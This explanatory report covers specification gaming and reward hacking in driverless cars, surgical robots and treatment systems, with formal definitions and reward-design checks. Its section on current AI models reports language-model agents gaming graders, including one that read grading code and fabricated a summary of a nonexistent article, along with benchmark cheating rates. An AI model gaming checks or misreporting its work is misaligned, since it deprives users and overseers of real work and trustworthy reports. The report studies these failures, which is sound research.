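# Specification gaming in self-driving cars, surgical robots and other safety-critical systems: harms and rules

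## What specification gaming is and when it can injure people

Specification gaming occurs when a machine satisfies the objective its designers gave it without doing what they meant. Researchers also call it reward hacking, mostly when the machine learned the behaviour through reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. OpenAI's December 2016 post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes a well-known example. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, on fire and ramming other boats. It scored about 20% higher than human players on average without finishing the race.

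Specification gaming in a boat game hurts nobody, but the same kind of error matters far more in a safety-critical system, meaning one whose failure can kill or injure people. Examples include driverless cars, surgical robots and programs that recommend drug doses. Most proven cases of gaming come from simulation. Accidents on roads and in hospitals tend to have mixed or disputed causes, so anyone who judges such a system must first work out whether its objective was at fault.

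### Objective, reward, policy and proxy

*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines specification as the task of conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want. For most tasks, this is hard to do in precise mathematical language. A commuter in a self-driving car, for example, wants a quick, safe, lawful and reasonably comfortable trip, but engineers cannot enter that wish into a computer as it stands. Instead, the car has an objective, which is whatever its designers build or train it to achieve, written as a reward, a cost function, a rule or a set of examples.

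Suppose the designers choose a reward function, a formula that scores each step of the car's behaviour. The learning system is trained to maximise the total score. This formula subtracts one point for every second on the road and 10,000 points for a collision. Travel time and collisions are proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for the good trip the commuter wants. Training then produces a policy, which maps what the car senses to what it does.

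One possible policy keeps a two-second gap to the car ahead and takes 22 minutes. Another tailgates and takes 20, but causes one extra collision in every thousand trips. Tailgating saves 120 points a trip and adds, on average, only 10 points in collision penalties, so training will favour it. The designers included the collision penalty to prevent this, but it would have to exceed 120,000 points to make tailgating score worse. Their objective is misspecified because it ranks a worse behaviour above a better one. An objective is also misspecified if it omits something that matters, as this one omits passengers' comfort and red lights.

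### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) defined this intuition formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) be the total true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) the total proxy reward it earns on average. The pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, as in the example of the tailgating car.

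Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth one point. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is incomplete but safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being truly worth less. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but is truly worth less (1 against 2). Rounding the values can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives one point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is truly worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined. As a rough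 guide, Skalse and colleagues suggest that leaving details out is safe as long as all of them together do not outweigh any single detail that stays in. They add that in general it is not obvious what a safe proxy must look like.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may choose among all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally. This is because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. When two linear functions do not rise in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. They also show that useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, though a given design team may not have found one.

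Calling a proxy reward hackable means that a bad trade exists somewhere among the possible policies, not that training will find it. The definition also counts harmless mismatches, such as an elaborate behaviour that would earn little proxy reward and much true reward but that no training run would ever find. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser one in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts from a reference policy, which for a car might be ordinary careful driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward with respect to that policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is probably the more practical standard for someone who has to approve a vehicle, since it tests whether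 optimising the objective left the car worse than the baseline. The strict definition is still useful because it explains why nobody should expect a proof that a realistic driving objective is safe to optimise without limit.

### Three faults, and what is merely broken

Gaming by the system is only one way an objective can go wrong. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which caused the learned model that scored it to give it a high score by mistake. No designer had asked for this behavior, but the robot learned it because it scored well.

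In other cases the designers wrote a bad rule and the system followed it. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States (a software recall may be a remote update) because a test version of its driver-assistance software let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour when it detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby. Tesla's engineers had programmed this deliberately, so the car was not exploiting a loophole. Tesla said it knew of no resulting crashes or injuries. A rule can also be too strict. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) discusses a car that can pass an obstacle in its lane only by crossing a solid centre line. A car that never crosses the line may stop where other drivers do not expect it to, and risk being hit from behind.

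Sometimes nobody has specified what the system should do in a particular case. Burton and colleagues give the example of the AI Clinician, an experimental program that advises on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It uses only the data that staff enter in the electronic record, which leaves out some of the body's fluid losses. The program might therefore suggest more fluid when any doctor at the bedside could see that the patient already had too much. Burton and colleagues foresee this hazard but report no injury from it.

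Burton and colleagues call the underlying problem the semantic gap, meaning the difference between what designers implicitly intend and the explicit specification engineers build from. They trace it to three causes. The surroundings, such as a city street, are too complex and changeable to describe in full. The system itself is complex and may change as it learns. And the machine takes over decisions that used to rest on human interpretation, ethical judgement and knowledge of the law. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality, has a related term, "insufficiency of specification", for a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition occurs. Both terms fit the unspecified case best, but they also cover wrong rules, and gaming exploits the gap too. An investigator who finds an insufficient specification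 therefore still has to ask whether the harm came from a missing rule, a wrong rule or gaming.

All three differ from a malfunction, in which a part or a program fails to do what its specification requires, such as when a radar unit stops working, a brake command never arrives, or a line of code divides by zero. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if every component had worked exactly as specified. If so, the objective or the specification may be at fault.

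Perception errors can be mistaken for specification gaming. Burton and colleagues describe an image classifier that gives an 83% probability that a patch of a video frame is a pedestrian. In the next, almost identical frame, it gives 26% for a human and 67% for a road sign. Nothing has broken, and the driving objective may be sound, but the car is acting on a false picture of the road. Changing the reward for driving would not fix the error.

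### How an objective gets into the machine

Burton and colleagues divide an automated driving system into components for sensing, understanding, decision and action. The objective mostly affects the decision component, and designers have four main ways to build it in.

The oldest kind of specification is a hand-written rule, such as stopping at a red light or, for a surgical robot, keeping the instrument out of a marked zone around an artery. These rules are easy to inspect, but they cover only the situations that the people who wrote them thought of.

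A planner's cost function is more flexible. The planner generates many candidate paths, adds up penalties for each (closeness to obstacles, harsh braking, delay) and follows the path with the lowest total. A suturing robot can choose a needle path in the same way, with penalties for strain on the tissue and uneven stitches. Even without machine learning, the weights on these penalties determine how much risk the machine will accept to save a second, and the search for the lowest total can find a path that the designers never imagined.

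When designers cannot write a formula for the reward, they can train a model to predict how people would compare or rate examples of behaviour, then train the system using the model's predictions as the reward. This learned reward is still a proxy, and a system can learn to exploit its errors, as the grasping robot shows. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy separately before deployment.

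The last method is imitation, in which the machine's objective is to match recordings of human driving or surgeons' hand movements as closely as possible. A car trained on drivers who roll through stop signs will tend to roll through them too. Recordings of good drivers also contain little about the emergencies those drivers avoid.

Real machines often combine these methods, for instance with a learned policy that generates possible manoeuvres, a cost function used to choose among them and fixed rules that can block the choice. The objective may therefore be spread over several places, and a reviewer needs to see all of them. Burton and colleagues point out that machine learning shifts the difficulty of specification from writing down the intended behaviour to demonstrating that the learned behaviour matches the intent.

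### Who can still intervene

A flawed objective can injure someone when it guides a vehicle, an instrument or a treatment and nothing stops the resulting action in time. How much depends on the person in charge is set by the level of autonomy, a grade for how much of the task the machine does and how much a human must supervise. For cars, the usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed a similar six-step scale for medical robots. Western University, where one of the co-authors works, placed the fully human-controlled devices then in wide use at one end of the scale and described the other end as science fiction.

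| Level | Driving (SAE) | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation: a human drives, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency braking | No autonomy: the robot follows the surgeon's movements |
| 1 | Driver assistance: the system steers or controls speed | Robot assistance: the robot guides or steadies, the surgeon keeps continuous control |
| 2 | Partial automation: the system does both, the driver watches the road throughout | Task autonomy: the robot carries out a task the surgeon starts, such as a row of stitches |
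| 3 | Conditional automation: the system drives in set conditions, a human takes over on request | Conditional autonomy: the robot proposes strategies, the surgeon chooses or approves one |
| 4 | High automation: the system drives in set conditions and needs no human fallback | High autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision |
| 5 | Full automation: the system drives wherever a human could | Full autonomy: the robot performs the whole operation without a human |

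The level numbers are not equivalent for surgical robots and cars. A doctor still supervises a level 4 surgical robot, while a level 4 car cannot rely on a person to take over. Burton and colleagues conclude that the car's specification must therefore define what to do in every situation, including those in which the car cannot reach a completely safe state.

Human supervision at the lower levels gives less protection than the table suggests. The AI Clinician only advises, and a doctor makes the final decision. But Burton and colleagues warn that busy clinicians may come to rely on its recommendations without questioning them, in which case the program is effectively making the decision.

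### Gaming in current AI models

The best recent counts of specification gaming come from software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer. These counts can't be used to estimate how often a car or surgical robot would game its objective, but they are relevant to whether the problem goes away by itself as AI improves.

Specification gaming has not injured anyone so far. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not want. In one, the model had to complete a batch of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. Every model they tested gamed the specification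 at least some of the time in most of the settings.

They also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The training raised the rate of gaming in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Part of that rise may reflect greater ability more than a greater tendency to cheat, because some of the models before training could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Most of the models in the study date from 2025.

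Rates of specification gaming vary widely among newer models. In December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan published a tracker in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8% of its runs. These estimates are imprecise because Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a plausible range from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even the lowest rate matters for a system that works all day. An agent that games 0.8% of its opportunities has about a 55% chance of gaming at least once in a hundred opportunities, if they are independent.

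Cheating rates for the same models vary between tests. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted chances to cheat in assignments that called for honest work. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for banned shortcuts in its own tests of hacking skill, without prompting any model to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates between 9.1% and 14.1% for four of the models, over 475 runs each. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the transcripts can miss cases.

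The wording of a prompt also affects how much agents cheat. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess test whose original prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms available. When they changed one sentence to ask for a demonstration of chess ability with other players, cheating fell sharply.

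## Checking a driving objective before training

Simple arithmetic can reveal many of the faults in a driving reward before anyone trains a car on it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight sanity checks for finding such faults. The researchers applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in depth, usually writing to the papers' authors for details of the reward function. The papers appeared between 2017 and 2020, so the results show how researchers designed rewards in those years and are not evidence about cars now on the road.

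Knox and colleagues treat a failure on any of the first four checks as a flaw in the reward, and a failure on any of the other four as a warning to look more closely.

### Unsafe shaping

The first check is for reward shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour that designers think will lead to success. Designers add it because much of a trip's value depends on whether the car arrives, and a system that rarely arrives early in training gets little useful feedback. Knox and colleagues recommend specifying how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them.

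Thirteen of the 19 papers broke this rule, and two more arguably did. Some penalised the car for leaving the centre of its lane, changing lanes or not steering straight. One rewarded overtaking. These habits are reasonable most of the time, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

Any safety a car gives up to keep to the centre of the lane is lost for no benefit, because keeping to the centre has no value of its own. Other parts of a reward can also conflict with safety. A penalty for using fuel, for instance, gives the car a reason not to accelerate out of danger. But people want to save fuel. If the designers weight the fuel penalty correctly, it will be negligible next to the penalty for a collision, and any trade between them will improve the trip overall.

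Some forms of shaping are provably harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known one in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the car is to its destination. For each move from s to s′, the car receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here γ is the discount factor, the number by which the learning system multiplies a reward for each step of delay. If γ is 1, the extra rewards over a whole trip add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, whatever the car did in between, so driving in circles earns no extra reward. As long as every possible ending has the same potential, the shaping leaves the ranking of trips unchanged.

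Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in depth used shaping. None of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or offered a guarantee of this kind.

### Crashing or staying parked

For the second check, a reviewer picks two trips that nearly everyone would rank the same way and tests whether the reward function ranks them that way too. Knox and colleagues chose a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a trip in which the car never leaves its parking space. They could test nine of the ten reward functions, since collisions were impossible in the tenth, and seven of the nine gave the drive with the crash a higher score.

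A designer can easily and accidentally write a reward that scores crashing above staying parked. Suppose a 10 km trip earns 1 point per km and a crash subtracts C points. With C = 2, a car that crashes halfway scores 5 − 2 = 3, while a parked car scores 0.

The published rewards failed in different ways. In *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, 2019), the car gained up to 5 points for speed every tenth of a second and lost 10 for a collision, so it could make up for a crash in a fifth of a second. In *Learning hierarchical behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving* (Wang and colleagues, 2020), the car lost 50 points for a collision, but the bigger fault was that it also lost points for falling short of its target speed, even when it was waiting. Knox and colleagues estimated that a parked car ended about 3,700 points down,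 while one that crashed halfway ended 175 points up.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes the same problem for a car stuck behind an obstacle. The penalties for lack of progress can add up until they exceed the penalty for driving into the obstacle.

### How many crashes a reward tolerates

A reward may rank a crash below parking and still accept far too many crashes. The third check measures its risk tolerance by finding an indifference point. This is the probability p of a successful trip at which driving, with its risk of a crash, scores the same on average as staying parked. If G is the total score of a trip, then

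G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

In the example above, let the crash penalty be C = 100. A successful trip scores 10, a crash halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95, and parking still scores 0. The equation becomes 0 = 10p − 95(1 − p), which gives p = 95/105, or about 0.905. That is 9.5 successful trips for every crash. The successful trips cover 95 km and the crashed one covers 5, so driving scores at least as well as parking if the car crashes no more than once per 100 km.

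The match between 100 points and 100 km is no coincidence. For a trip of L km, success scores L and a crash halfway scores L/2 − C. At the indifference point the number of successful trips per crash is

p / (1 − p) = (C − L/2) / L

The distance driven per crash is L times this number, plus the L/2 km of the crashed trip. The L/2 terms cancel, leaving C. A reward of 1 point per km therefore allows one crash every C km, however long the trips are. If the car earns r points per km, it allows one every C/r km. The reward with C = 2 failed because it allows a crash every 2 km, and a car that crashes 5 km into every trip crashes less often than that.

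A designer can also use the formula in reverse, to calculate the penalty from a safety target. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites a US average of about 829,000 km of human driving per police-reported crash, and a figure as low as 24,800 km for San Francisco. If the reward is 1 point per km, the crash penalty would need to be 829,000 points to set the US average as the target, or 24,800 points for the San Francisco figure.

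Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with a deliberately low benchmark, the estimated crash rate of drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17. They calculated it by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37, a published estimate of the added risk from driving drunk. None of the rewards required safer driving than this benchmark. The strictest, from *LeTS-Drive* (Cai and colleagues, 2019), allowed one crash every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the estimated rate for the drunk teenagers.

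A collision penalty can be judged only by comparing it with the rest of the reward. In *LeTS-Drive*, the car lost about 2,300 points for hitting something at its average speed. It lost only 31 points in time and acceleration penalties on a successful trip, and 120 if it stood still until time ran out. Driving therefore scored about 89 points better than waiting on each successful trip. Trips were only 40 metres long, so after about 26 of them, or 1 km, that advantage equalled the penalty for a crash.

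These estimates depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, but Knox and colleagues expect that other reasonable assumptions would not change the overall picture. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, and they say nobody should judge it by real-world standards. The indifference point describes the reward and does not predict how often the trained car will crash. A car may drive far more safely than its reward requires, because a crash usually ends the trip and the car loses any reward it could still have collected.

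A practical objection to large crash penalties is that they can teach the car not to move. An untrained system crashes constantly, so if each crash carries a huge penalty, staying parked may score better than driving at its current skill level. The system may then settle on staying parked and never gather the experience it needs to improve.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest two solutions. Designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or they can set the true crash penalty at a level that would be acceptable on real roads, begin training with a smaller one and raise it in stages to the true level as the driving improves. The smaller penalties then serve only as temporary shaping. The researchers add that no single lenient penalty suits the whole of training, because the penalty needed to discourage crashes grows as the car gets better.

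Knox and colleagues did not test either remedy, but there is some evidence for the first. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier system whose reward contained only penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward would be never to move. The system learned to drive anyway, partly because its designers also trained it to imitate human drivers, and partly because the surrounding cars in its simulator replayed recorded journeys and would run into a stationary vehicle.

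### Loopholes

The fourth check usually starts from something odd that a trained car does. The reviewer scores the trip as the car drove it, then scores it again with the smallest change that removes the odd behaviour. If the worse trip scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. A reviewer who can guess likely tricks can run the same comparison on imagined trips before training starts.

Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, and suspect that designers had already noticed them and removed them by tuning the reward. They did find a subtle one in a racing system by Jaritz and colleagues (2018). Its reward penalised distance from the centre of the track, so the car stayed near the centre even where a racing driver would cut the corner.

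Jaeger and colleagues found a clearer case when they retrained Roach, a driving system from 2021. Roach's reward function gave the car a reward for matching a desired speed, which hand-written rules calculated at each moment. At a red light the desired speed was zero, so a stationary car received the full reward for speed. Lights in the simulator stayed red for a long time and green only briefly. In some training runs the car learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one. In most of these runs it eventually stopped doing this, but cars driven by the finished policies still slowed down as they approached green lights.

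This is specification gaming in simulation. It came from reward shaping, because the reward was based on how the car drove instead of whether it arrived. The design derives from a reward by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2020), one of the seven that Knox and colleagues had found to score a crash higher than parking.

### Four warning signs

The fifth check is for missing attributes. Knox and colleagues list what a driving reward might need to cover: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Abouelazm and colleagues found nine designs that left out comfort. Many also applied the same penalty to every collision, so a low-speed bump was penalized as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

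The sixth check is for attributes that overlap. A reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair bills counts the damage to the car twice, which makes the combined effect hard to predict.

The seventh check is whether the reward was designed by trial and error. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights until the trained car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way suits one learning algorithm, one length of training and one set of situations, and its effects elsewhere are unknown. Knox and colleagues make two exceptions. Designers may tune shaping rewards kept separate from the true reward, and they may correct the true reward when watching the car changes their view of what good driving is.

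The last check is whether a paper describes the whole problem. Only one of the ten papers gave the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end a drive and the length of a time step. A reviewer needs these details to calculate an indifference point. The result for *LeTS-Drive*, for example, depends on its time limit.

Designers resort to trial and error partly because they have no principled way to weigh minutes against injuries. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all outcomes in money. US government agencies already do this for small risks of death, and in 2020 the Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per life. The third check works on such a reward too. If each kilometre of driving brings a net benefit of $1, the reward breaks even at one death every 11.6 million km, which a regulator can compare with the record of human drivers.

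### What newer rewards fix and repeat

Learned driving has improved a great deal in simulation since 2021, partly because of better rewards, but several of the old flaws remain.

Jaeger and colleagues removed almost all the reward shaping. Their car earns a point for each percent of the route it completes. Lesser infractions such as speeding reduce the points it earns at that moment, while a collision or running a red light ends the drive and deducts 1 point. Because the total cannot exceed 100 points, the car cannot collect reward indefinitely at a traffic light.

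The simpler reward also worked better in large-scale training. When Jaeger and colleagues quadrupled the size of the training batches, the car's score on a driving benchmark rose from 21 to 38 with the new reward but fell from 34 to 2 with Roach's. With Roach's reward, the car stayed still on many routes because it could get a high reward for its position and heading without moving. After much longer training with the new reward, the score reached 64, and the car hit other vehicles about one-seventh as often as the original Roach.

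Yet this reward fails the second check. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that, early in training, the car would not lose points for starting to drive. This is the same practical objection to large penalties as before, but they did not raise the penalty later.

The crash rate can still fall because a crash forfeits the rest of the route, which gives the car a strong reason to finish safely. The flaw matters when the safe choice is to give up. Suppose that halfway along the route the car must either stop for good or squeeze through a gap, with a probability q of crashing there. Squeezing through earns 50(1 − q) − q points on average, and stopping earns 0. Squeezing through therefore has the higher expected reward unless q is at least 50/51, or about 98%.

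Other researchers have relied on scale. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, at Apple, trained a policy called Gigaflow over 1.6 billion simulated km of self-play, in which copies of the policy control the vehicles in traffic and learn from driving among one another. They describe the reward as minimalistic, but the car still earns reward for staying centred in its lane and for moving forward. They added the reward for moving forward partly because it sped up early training, which makes it shaping in Knox and colleagues' sense.

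Their main innovation is to vary risk tolerance by giving each simulated driver its own random weights for collisions, comfort, red lights and so on. The policy receives the weights of the driver it controls as input, but not those of other drivers. The training traffic includes both timid and reckless drivers. After training, an operator can make the car more cautious by changing the weights, without retraining the policy. This helps with the third check, though somebody still has to choose weights that correspond to an acceptable crash rate.

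With the weights set for safety, Gigaflow averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, several times the average distance US human drivers cover between police-reported crashes. The two numbers are not directly comparable because Gigaflow was driving in a simulator among copies of itself that were also weighted for safety.

Gigaflow's designers also dealt with a loophole at traffic lights. Because a discount factor shrinks later rewards, a car facing a long wait may gain by running the light and taking the penalty. The designers limited red lights in training to 10 seconds so that a car with a high red-light penalty would never gain by running one. The trained cars waited at much longer lights in other simulators. But the reward itself did not change, so further training with long red lights could bring the incentive back.

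*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a 2026 benchmark study, qualifies both claims. It trained driving policies by self-play for up to 100 billion steps, once with a simple reward and once with a shaped one. More training did not close the gap between how the policies drove among copies of themselves and among cars that followed a standard hand-written model. The study also notes that with random reward weights, designers put their effort into choosing the range of weights instead of shaping the reward, so they may still need trial and error.

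The University of Tartu in Estonia has built a similar system that it hopes to run on a real car in the city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) lists all the reward coefficients, so anyone can apply the third check. The car gains 0.25 points at each waypoint, and waypoints are about 5 seconds apart at the speed limit. At the strictest setting, the car loses 1 + 0.1v points for a collision, where v is the speed in metres per second. At 50 km/h that is about 2.4 points, which the car regains in just under ten waypoints. Leaving aside some very small terms, the car breaks even on points if it crashes about once every 660 metres.

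Training drives in Tartu lasted at most 40 seconds, or eight waypoints. At 50 km/h, a crash during such a drive always scores below parking, so the reward appears to pass the second check. It fails on a trip across town, because a car that crashes after a minute of clean driving still has a positive score. A reviewer should run the second check on trips as long as the real ones.

The trained car also exploited a loophole in the penalty for running red lights. The simulator marks a red light with a line across the lane entering the junction, and the car loses points for crossing the line. Sometimes the car avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line. Sisask and colleagues attribute about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected to this manoeuvre. Most of the rest arose because the test simulator defined a violation differently from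 the training simulator. Sisask and colleagues do not know why Gigaflow committed very few violations with what seems to be a similar reward.

The car's failures at stop signs have another cause. The city map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so the designers chose not to penalise crossing either kind of line. The car drove through stop signs when no other vehicle was coming. In 14% of the 117 violations the team watched, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The car also received no reward for giving way to pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk, and in 15% of cases where a pedestrian was already crossing, it drove in front of them. The designers had left both rules out of the reward, so neither problem is specification gaming.

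Sisask and colleagues propose penalties for driving through a junction on red and for passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross. Some rules are harder to turn into a formula. For example, the researchers have not yet found a general way to calculate whether a car gave way at a line.

For this reason, several groups are adding human driving data to self-play. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce conventions that work among the machines but not with people. In the Tartu tests, for example, when two of the cars approached a junction on a collision course, they never crashed, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road, which a human driver would not expect.

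*SPACeR* (2025) uses a model of human driving to reward the car for driving as a person would. Under the first check, this counts as shaping unless being predictable to other people is itself a goal. It probably is on a shared road, but the reward can also teach the car human drivers' faults, as imitation can. Knox and colleagues recommend applying their checks to learned rewards as well.

PlusAI (2026) trains driverless-truck software by self-play. It adds a hard limit through a separate safety layer, which checks the learned policy's proposed paths for collisions before the truck commits to one.

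## Checking the objective of a surgical or treatment system

A driving simulator registers a crash immediately, but a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a treatment worked and may never find out which decision made the difference. In sepsis, for example, an infection causes life-threatening organ failure, and doctors adjust fluids and drugs every few hours. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that doctors see whether the patient survives only after a long sequence of these decisions.

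A surgical robot gets quicker feedback, but harm to tissue is hard to measure. A simulator can count how often an instrument touches the liver, but the count does not show how badly a patient would bleed. Designers therefore tend to reward what they can measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics* (Qian and Ren, 2023) tabulates nine studies of automated ultrasound scanning, none of which rewarded a correct diagnosis. Eight used hand-designed rewards for factors such as probe position, image quality or contact force, and the ninth used a learned reward.

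Experts also disagree about which treatment is best. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) says that only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) says that fluids and blood-pressure drugs strongly affect sepsis patients on average, but that their effect on any one patient is largely unknowable. A reviewer of a medical objective therefore often has no starting comparison as easy as that between a crash and a parked car, which nearly everyone ranks the same way.

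### A loophole in simulated keyhole surgery

*LapGym* (Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues, 2023) presents 12 simulated tasks for training robots in keyhole surgery, which is done through small cuts with long, thin instruments. At each step the robot's reward is a weighted sum, r = Σ wᵢψᵢ, where each ψᵢ measures something about the scene and wᵢ is its weight.

In one task the robot controls a ligating loop, a noose that surgeons tighten around tissue to close it off. The simulated tissue is a soft, hollow cylinder with a yellow ring marked on it. The robot must guide the loop over the cylinder until it is level with the ring, then tighten it to a set length. The main terms of the reward are as follows.

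| What happens | Points |
|---|---|
| The loop moves closer to the ring | 100 per unit of distance gained |
| The loop is away from the ring | −0.05 per unit of distance, at each step |
| The loop overlaps the ring | 0.8 times the overlap, at each step |
| The loop closes around the ring | 0.5 |
| The loop closes in thin air | −0.1 |
| The robot completes the task | 100, and the run ends |

The overlap term is reward shaping that helps the robot learn the subtle difference between successful and unsuccessful runs. But completing the task ends the run, so the robot stops earning overlap points. Scheikl and colleagues warn that if the weight on overlap is too high, the robot will only try to maximise the overlap and not finish the task.

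The weights published in *LapGym* are enough to estimate how high is too high. Assume that overlap runs from 0 to 1, and ignore the smaller terms. A run lasts at most 500 steps, and the discount factor is 0.995. If the loop is in place with N steps left, tightening it at once earns about 100 points. Holding it still earns

0.8 × (1 + 0.995 + 0.995² + … + 0.995ᴺ⁻¹) = 160 × (1 − 0.995ᴺ)

This exceeds 100 when N is 196 or more. A robot that gets the loop into place within the first 304 steps therefore scores higher by never tightening it. The weight would have to fall below about 0.54 for tightening to score higher even with all 500 steps left.

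The calculation shows an incentive but does not prove that the trained robots followed it. The best policies completed this task in about 40% of attempts. Too little practice could explain the failures, because the simulation ran so slowly that training stopped after less than a tenth of the planned steps.

This loophole resembles the one that led a simulated car to wait at green lights. Both rewards give points at every step for being in a certain state, instead of for reaching a result. Scheikl and colleagues suggest subtracting points for each step the robot takes, though that adds another weight to tune. They also suggest shrinking the shaping rewards during training until only the reward for success remains. The potential-based formula of Ng, Harada and Russell would work too. If overlap were the potential, the robot would earn the points once, when the loop arrived, and lose a little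 at each step it stayed there.

### When ending a run rewards the violation

Scheikl and colleagues found in early experiments that ending a training run as soon as the robot did something dangerous made learning more likely to fail, presumably because it makes gaming easier.

Suppose a robot loses 0.1 points at each step until it reaches its target, and loses 10 points if it touches an artery, which also ends the run. A robot that has not yet learned to reach the target loses 50 points over 500 steps, but only about 10 if it touches the artery immediately.

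Ending the run after a violation deters the robot only if it would have earned more reward by continuing, as with Jaeger and colleagues' driving reward. In the surgical example, ending the run lets the robot avoid further negative reward. In all but one of the *LapGym* tasks, only success ends a run early. The exception is a rope-cutting task, which also ends when the robot has cut too many wrong ropes to succeed.

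The penalties for harming tissue also need checking. In a task modelled on gallbladder removal, the robot loses 0.1 points for each step in which its electric cutting hook touches the liver, and gains 200 for completing the task. In a dissection task, it gains 0.5 points for cutting the connective tissue and loses 0.1 for cutting the flap it should preserve, so five wrong cuts cancel out one right one, a trade-off that would be unacceptable in a patient.

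Scheikl and colleagues offer these weights as defaults that users can change. They suggest raising the penalties in stages, as Knox and colleagues do for crashes. Designers can also add limits that no reward can outweigh. Pore and colleagues used formal verification in this way for tissue retraction in 2021.

### Rewarding survival

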